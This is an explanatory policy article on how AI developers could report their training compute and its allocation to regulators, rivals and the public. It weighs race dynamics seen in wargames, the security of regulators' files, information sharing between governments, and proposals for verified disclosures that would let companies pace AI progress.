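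In games where all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing to advance as fast as they could. When teams kept projects secret, their success often depended on whether rivals managed to hack them. Teams stole research from one another in every kind of game, and players who thought they were winning were often shocked to find near the end that a rival had taken their work. Some players signed agreements to slow down but carried on in secret.

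The most dangerous moment often came when a team discovered that it was losing. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The runner-up might have learned of the leader's progress from published research or from spying, so neither openness nor secrecy reliably prevented the attack. The game's organisers also noticed that building up conventional forces could be less destabilising than building up cyberattack capabilities, and suggest this may be because other players can see conventional forces grow, while cyber forces can grow in private.

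Players also cut corners on safety. Those playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but tended to neglect it as they neared the most advanced AI. No team delayed using such a system because of safety concerns, although the organisers explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

The games are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how likely it is. The organisers designed them to resemble a race, and dice decided many outcomes. Most players came from the United States and Europe, including those who played Chinese leaders. The findings rely on the recollections of three organisers, who had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The organisers also didn't run matched sets of open and secret games to compare. When a research breakthrough is public in the games, everyone can use it, which is much closer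 to DeepSeek's publication of its methods than to a report that gives only a compute total.

After running their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried that governments know too little about what AI companies are doing. They think transparency rules could be critical, "even if just for government officials". Limiting disclosure to officials would keep sensitive information from competing companies. But in the games, governments also competed with each other, and they often worked with their own country's companies to hack or sabotage the other side.

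## Can reports serve oversight without helping rivals race?

Reports can largely serve oversight without helping rivals race, because the authority and rivals don't have to read the same document. A law can give the authority an exact compute total and give everyone else a rougher figure, a later one or none at all. The drawback is that the public then has little evidence for judging either the companies or the officials who supervise them. Some proposals from late 2026 would instead let rivals read certain figures, on the theory that companies will slow down more readily if they can see others doing so.

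### One training run, five kinds of report

Suppose an imaginary American developer called Alder starts training a model on 100,000 H100 chips in January. The run takes 87 days at 40% utilisation and uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Alder releases the model in June, and outsiders can then estimate its training compute from its test scores. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they would typically fall between 1.4 × 10^26 and 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

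| Form of report | What the authority gains | What a rival could learn | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | The exact total, before training starts if the law requires it | Nothing, unless the file leaks | Any way to judge Alder or the authority |
| Published range, 10^26 to 10^27 | Enough to apply the legal threshold | That Alder crossed the threshold, which its test scores already suggest | A way to compare developers within the range |
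| Exact total, published a year later | Outside experts who can check the figure, though late | The scale of an old run | The chance to react while the model is new |
| Industry total | A way to show the trend without naming companies | An upper limit for Alder, after subtracting its own compute | Knowledge of which company did what |
| Auditor's certificate | Assurance that the total is true | Whether Alder passed | The evidence behind the certificate |

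A wider published range protects Alder better. The range in the table contains all the typical guesses, so a rival learns almost nothing from it. A range from 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 would rule out roughly the upper half of those guesses. A narrow range also makes it easier for an estimation error to put Alder in the wrong range. With the 30% error that the EU permits, Alder could honestly estimate its total at 3.9 × 10^26 and land in the next range up. Wide ranges suit figures this imprecise. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to count, and accepts that companies need room for some practical approximations.

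Delaying disclosure makes a compute figure less useful to rivals because it goes out of date. If the largest runs keep growing 4.4-fold a year, a comparable run a year after Alder's would use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and a rival planning that run would gain little from Alder's old total. But the delay also makes the figure less useful to everyone else. The VentureBeat article *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a bill that offered developers protection from some lawsuits in return for technical disclosures. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for forecasting AI progress, tentatively endorsed the bill but warned that its 30-day gap between release and disclosure could be too long in a crisis.

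An industry total can reveal a good deal about each company's compute use when few companies contribute. Suppose Alder reports a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, two other developers report 1.5 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26, and the authority publishes only the sum, 5.7 × 10^26. The developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 can subtract its own figure and find that the other two used a combined 4.2 × 10^26. Each must have used at least 10^26 to be in the scheme, so Alder used no more than 3.2 × 10^26. That upper limit is as informative as a narrow range for Alder's figure would be. With a dozen contributors, the subtraction would reveal much less, and a foreign state with no company in the scheme could not do it.

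An auditor can check Alder's chip records and publish only a conclusion, but that conclusion is hard to trust if the auditor depends on Alder for its income. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that developers pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator. It would also cap the share of revenue a verifier could earn from one developer and require verifiers to rotate. Government examiners would do all the checking at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. If one developed, each developer would eventually choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. These rules largely answer Bullock's question about California's plan, which left open who would select and pay the verifiers. They would also give more people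 access to Alder's records, which increases the risk of a leak.

### How safe are a regulator's files?

Legal confidentiality stops an honest official from publishing Alder's total but doesn't protect it from theft. Intruders have broken into several American agencies that held companies' confidential records.

The closest parallel is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Plants holding dangerous chemicals had to use it to report their stocks, weaknesses and security plans. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to a device connected to the system. The device was made by the software company Ivanti, and CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's products four days before the intrusion began. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, and said it had encrypted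 the files and kept the keys out of reach. But it could not rule out unauthorised access, and it warned the plants in June. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, so the reports were at risk even though the government could no longer require new ones.

Thieves did profit from an earlier breach. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, and took earnings announcements that had been submitted but not yet published. According to the SEC, traders used at least 157 of them to make more than $4 million. The companies were about to publish the same figures, so the thieves' only advantage was seeing them early. A filing about Alder's January run would be valuable for the same reason, since it would give a rival months of warning before the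 model's release.

Breaches can also make companies less willing to cooperate. From 2023 until early 2025, intruders read emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The emails contained sensitive information about banks' finances. After the agency disclosed the breach, JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly sent it less information electronically.

An AI authority would have some advantages over these agencies. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report, so an authority could keep their filings on a few computers with no internet connection. It could also collect less data and delete it sooner, as the EU's confidentiality rule already requires. A thief who found Alder's compute total alongside the model's number of active parameters could work out how much training data Alder had used. An authority that needs both figures could at least store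 them separately.

### What governments pass to one another

Filings can also reach other governments legally. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should give to their counterparts abroad. It recommends that they share information by default if it contains no company secrets and a leak would neither help someone build more capable AI nor endanger national security. If either condition fails, the institutes should keep the information from the wider network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases should be decided individually.

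By this test, institutes should freely share standards for evaluating models and definitions of an AI incident. Thurnherr treats test results as a borderline case once the model is on sale, but would withhold them before then. A leak could harm the developer and might also point competitors towards research they hadn't thought promising.

Thurnherr doesn't classify compute totals, but her questions are easy to apply to Alder. A regulator could share its method for counting compute but should hold back Alder's January notice of the planned run. The compute total would probably remain a company secret even after the model's release, so the regulator should keep it out of the wider network too, though sharing a broad range might be acceptable.

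Thurnherr argues for caution partly because companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares too much. They can threaten this only while cooperation is voluntary, and she recognises that institutes would need companies' goodwill less if they could compel answers. A company under a mandatory reporting law therefore has more reason to want the law itself to limit sharing, as the EU does by requiring a confidentiality agreement with any foreign regulator.

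Sharing with a rival state is riskier still. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that cooperation can expose sensitive information or help a rival catch up. They consider research on verification methods among the more suitable areas for cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Governments could similarly share a method for auditing a data centre while keeping Alder's figures to themselves.

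### The case against secret filings

If Alder files its total in January and nothing happens, outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the run and found no cause for concern or never opened the file. BIS never described the answers to its 2024 survey, and the European Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI's incident report arrived. Secrecy can also hide officials who act too readily. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly uses unspecified criteria to stop companies from releasing models.

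Critics of secrecy often cite the rules for companies that sell shares to the public. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that standard public reports could build trust in AI as they did in stock markets. Under those rules, Anthropic filed the documents for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, which gave the public its first largely audited view of a leading AI company's finances. Competitors could read them too, which Anthropic accepted in order to raise money from investors.

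The filing still omits much of what a reader would need to understand Anthropic's use of computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and also offer its models on their cloud services. Sales through those services bring in over two-fifths of its revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*) object that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each company or earns through it, and that it had not filed its contracts for computing power. They want the SEC to ask for more information.

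Publishing a report doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. Under a voluntary scheme backed by the G7 group of wealthy democracies, AI developers publish accounts of how they manage risk. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that the scheme's flexible format attracted a variety of organisations but made their reports hard to compare. It was also unclear who should read the reports and for what purpose.

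The strongest objection to secrecy is that it keeps the public from checking the regulator's work. The regulator could partly answer this without exposing Alder by publishing how many filings it received, how many led to an examination and how long each examination took. The public could then see whether officials were doing their work, though not whether they had judged a particular model correctly.

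### Figures for rivals to read

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's proposal that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and let competitors see the results. Each company would regularly report how much of its compute went to improving AI, to safety research and to serving customers, and an independent auditor would check the report. The purpose is to make "pacing" possible, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

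Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how to produce the figures. The company first logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details such as who ran it and which model it used. Then it sorts the jobs. Anything that helps to make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Because companies own several kinds of chip, it converts the hours into a common unit before adding them up. The proposal gives an invented example of a company before and after it slows down:

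| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results also help to train models | 2% | 1% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work falls from 66% of the total to 20%, including the customer data that feeds back into training. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each company publish such a breakdown every two weeks. The report would also estimate its own error rate, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the research that the company says doesn't improve capabilities. Companies would first include these reports in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, then later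 move them to financial disclosures or another channel with heavier penalties for false statements.

This breakdown would reveal much that a compute total leaves out. Suppose Alder owns 500,000 chips and divides them as in the "before" column, with 330,000 on capabilities work. Its 3 × 10^26 FLOP run occupies 100,000 of those, so the compute total covers less than a third of Alder's capabilities work during those 87 days. In the "after" column, Alder would have 100,000 chips for capabilities work, just enough for the run.

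Lifland thinks it matters a great deal whether a rule also limits capabilities work outside large training runs. If it only delays those runs, researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Progress could then jump when the next run begins, and rivals could steal the unused improvements before that. Limiting all capabilities work avoids this build-up, but an authority can't enforce such a limit without knowing how the chips are being used.

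In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates compute, how much of its AI research AI does, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. It also expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

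### Would companies slow down if they could see others doing so?

Larsen and Dean argue that verified disclosures would let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down. As evidence of danger grew, companies could then compete to be more careful. They roughly estimate that if capabilities work were limited to 15% of compute from January 2027, an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) would come a year later. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and they would use it to set up more lasting rules. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

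Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the idea that faster detection reduces the gain from speeding up secretly. In one case, a firm that could speed up unseen for six months gained a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If Alder's rivals received a report every two weeks and the audit took another two, Alder could hide a change of pace for at most about four weeks, and its lead would shrink to two weeks' work. Publishing the reports a year late would protect Alder's secrets but prevent rivals from noticing in time that it had broken its promise.

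The percentages can mislead a reader who doesn't know how many chips the company owns. If Alder cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20% while its chip stock grew 3.3-fold, it would have as many chips on capabilities work as before. Lifland recognises this and wants auditors to verify the number of chips as well. But a company that publishes both figures gives its rivals a fairly accurate measure of its research effort.

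Early reports could also encourage racing. If they showed every leading developer devoting most of its compute to capabilities, each would have proof that the others were racing. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people tended to develop unsafely after seeing an opponent do so. Seeing a rival show restraint may encourage a company to do the same, but disclosure alone gives no company a strong reason to go first.

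Once companies have agreed on a limit, they don't need to see one another's exact figures. An auditor could certify that Alder's capabilities share was below 20% without revealing whether it was 19% or 12%. Lifland regards publication as ideal but less necessary than verification. Publication matters most before an agreement, when a company wants to show that it has slowed down voluntarily and an auditor has no agreed limit to check against.

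### Reporting how much AI research AI does

ARI's blueprint would have the federal government collect similar information but keep most of it from rivals. It covers companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would report every quarter how far they had automated their AI research, including the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories and the share of AI-produced work that a person had examined. They would also have to report any material change in automation within four business days.

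ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up every other danger and move faster than the government can update safety standards. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, so officials may find it harder to start collecting good information later. The filings could help settle whether automation leads to runaway progress or stalls. Companies now hold much of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

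The blueprint's timetable is modeled on the quarterly and urgent reports that listed companies file with the SEC. Those reports are public, but ARI's would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get summaries of only one category, covering safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual report on the whole industry. Because only a few companies would be covered, the government would have to design the industry figures carefully to prevent the kind of subtraction that exposed Alder. A company could face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

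Officials could learn from the filings ARI proposes that a company was automating its research quickly, but the company's competitors could not learn that it was holding back. The design therefore suits a government that intends to set and enforce limits itself, and does little for companies that want to restrain one another voluntarily. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the proposal in October, when a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

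Members of Congress have also proposed separating what developers tell officials from what they tell the public. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report confidentially to the Commerce Department on the risks of models in internal use, and report incidents within 72 hours. A bill announced by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, decide what developers must tell it and what they must tell the public. A Senate measure covered by Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, would also have the FTC enforce disclosure. A draft House bill would add a form of outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

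### Cost, trade secrets and foreign developers

Disclosing how compute is allocated would take far more work than reporting a total. BIS expected its quarterly reports to take each company about 330 hours a year. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would have to log and classify every job on its chips, and describe 780 projects a year if it reported 30 every two weeks. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to mislead. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, but it would add to the burden.

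They reply that testing a system early would make later regulation quicker to write and more workable. Executives who had to sign the reports would also want to check the figures for themselves. The shift in computing power could also bring in money, since the company in their example uses 51% of its compute to serve customers, up from 19%. The extra income might not make up for falling behind a competitor that kept improving its models, so the financial case still depends on others slowing down too.

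Trade secrets are harder to assess because the proposals ask for different amounts of detail. The AI Futures Project's categories don't separate pre-training from reinforcement learning, and the randomly chosen projects come only from work outside capabilities research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would like companies to publish the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning as well. That would give rivals one of the numbers they lack for estimating a model's size from a compute total.

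In its August 2026 report, IFP calls the commercial and geopolitical risks "manageable", arguing that most leading American and Chinese developers already understand the general science. It also argues that the public interest in figures about a particular company outweighs the commercial harm, though it would withhold some details of new breakthroughs. The claim about general science is plausible, but outsiders know much less about individual companies. When Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, Nesov cut his estimate for one series by a factor of four. IFP opposes a legal duty to publish these figures and would require public disclosure only of information about how companies manage risk.

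In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and Mehta (2026) weigh the benefits and limits of disclosure separately for each category of information. Their analysis is meant for both public documents and private reports. The same approach would suit compute. For example, Alder could publish the share of its chips devoted to safety research but tell only an authority when its next large run will begin.

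Foreign developers outside the scheme pose the most serious problem. A Chinese company could read Alder's reports every two weeks without publishing anything itself. IFP warns that rules enforced only at home might put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. The United States would also lose its lead in a one-year slowdown if the closest foreign developer were less than a year behind and didn't slow down too.

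Supporters of disclosure hope to extend it abroad. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether each state can check that the others are complying. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says states could verify the amount and allocation of compute now or soon, partly because only a few companies have enough of it. It also notes that compute is politically contested, since some countries already restrict chip exports. IFP wants the government and industry to develop verification technology together, and wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor foreign compute without the other state's help.

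None of this would by itself bring a Chinese developer into the scheme. American companies could still use the disclosures to restrain one another as long as their strongest competitors were also American. But once Alder's closest competitor was a company that didn't report, that company could see from Alder's figures how much Alder was holding back, and Alder would learn nothing in return.
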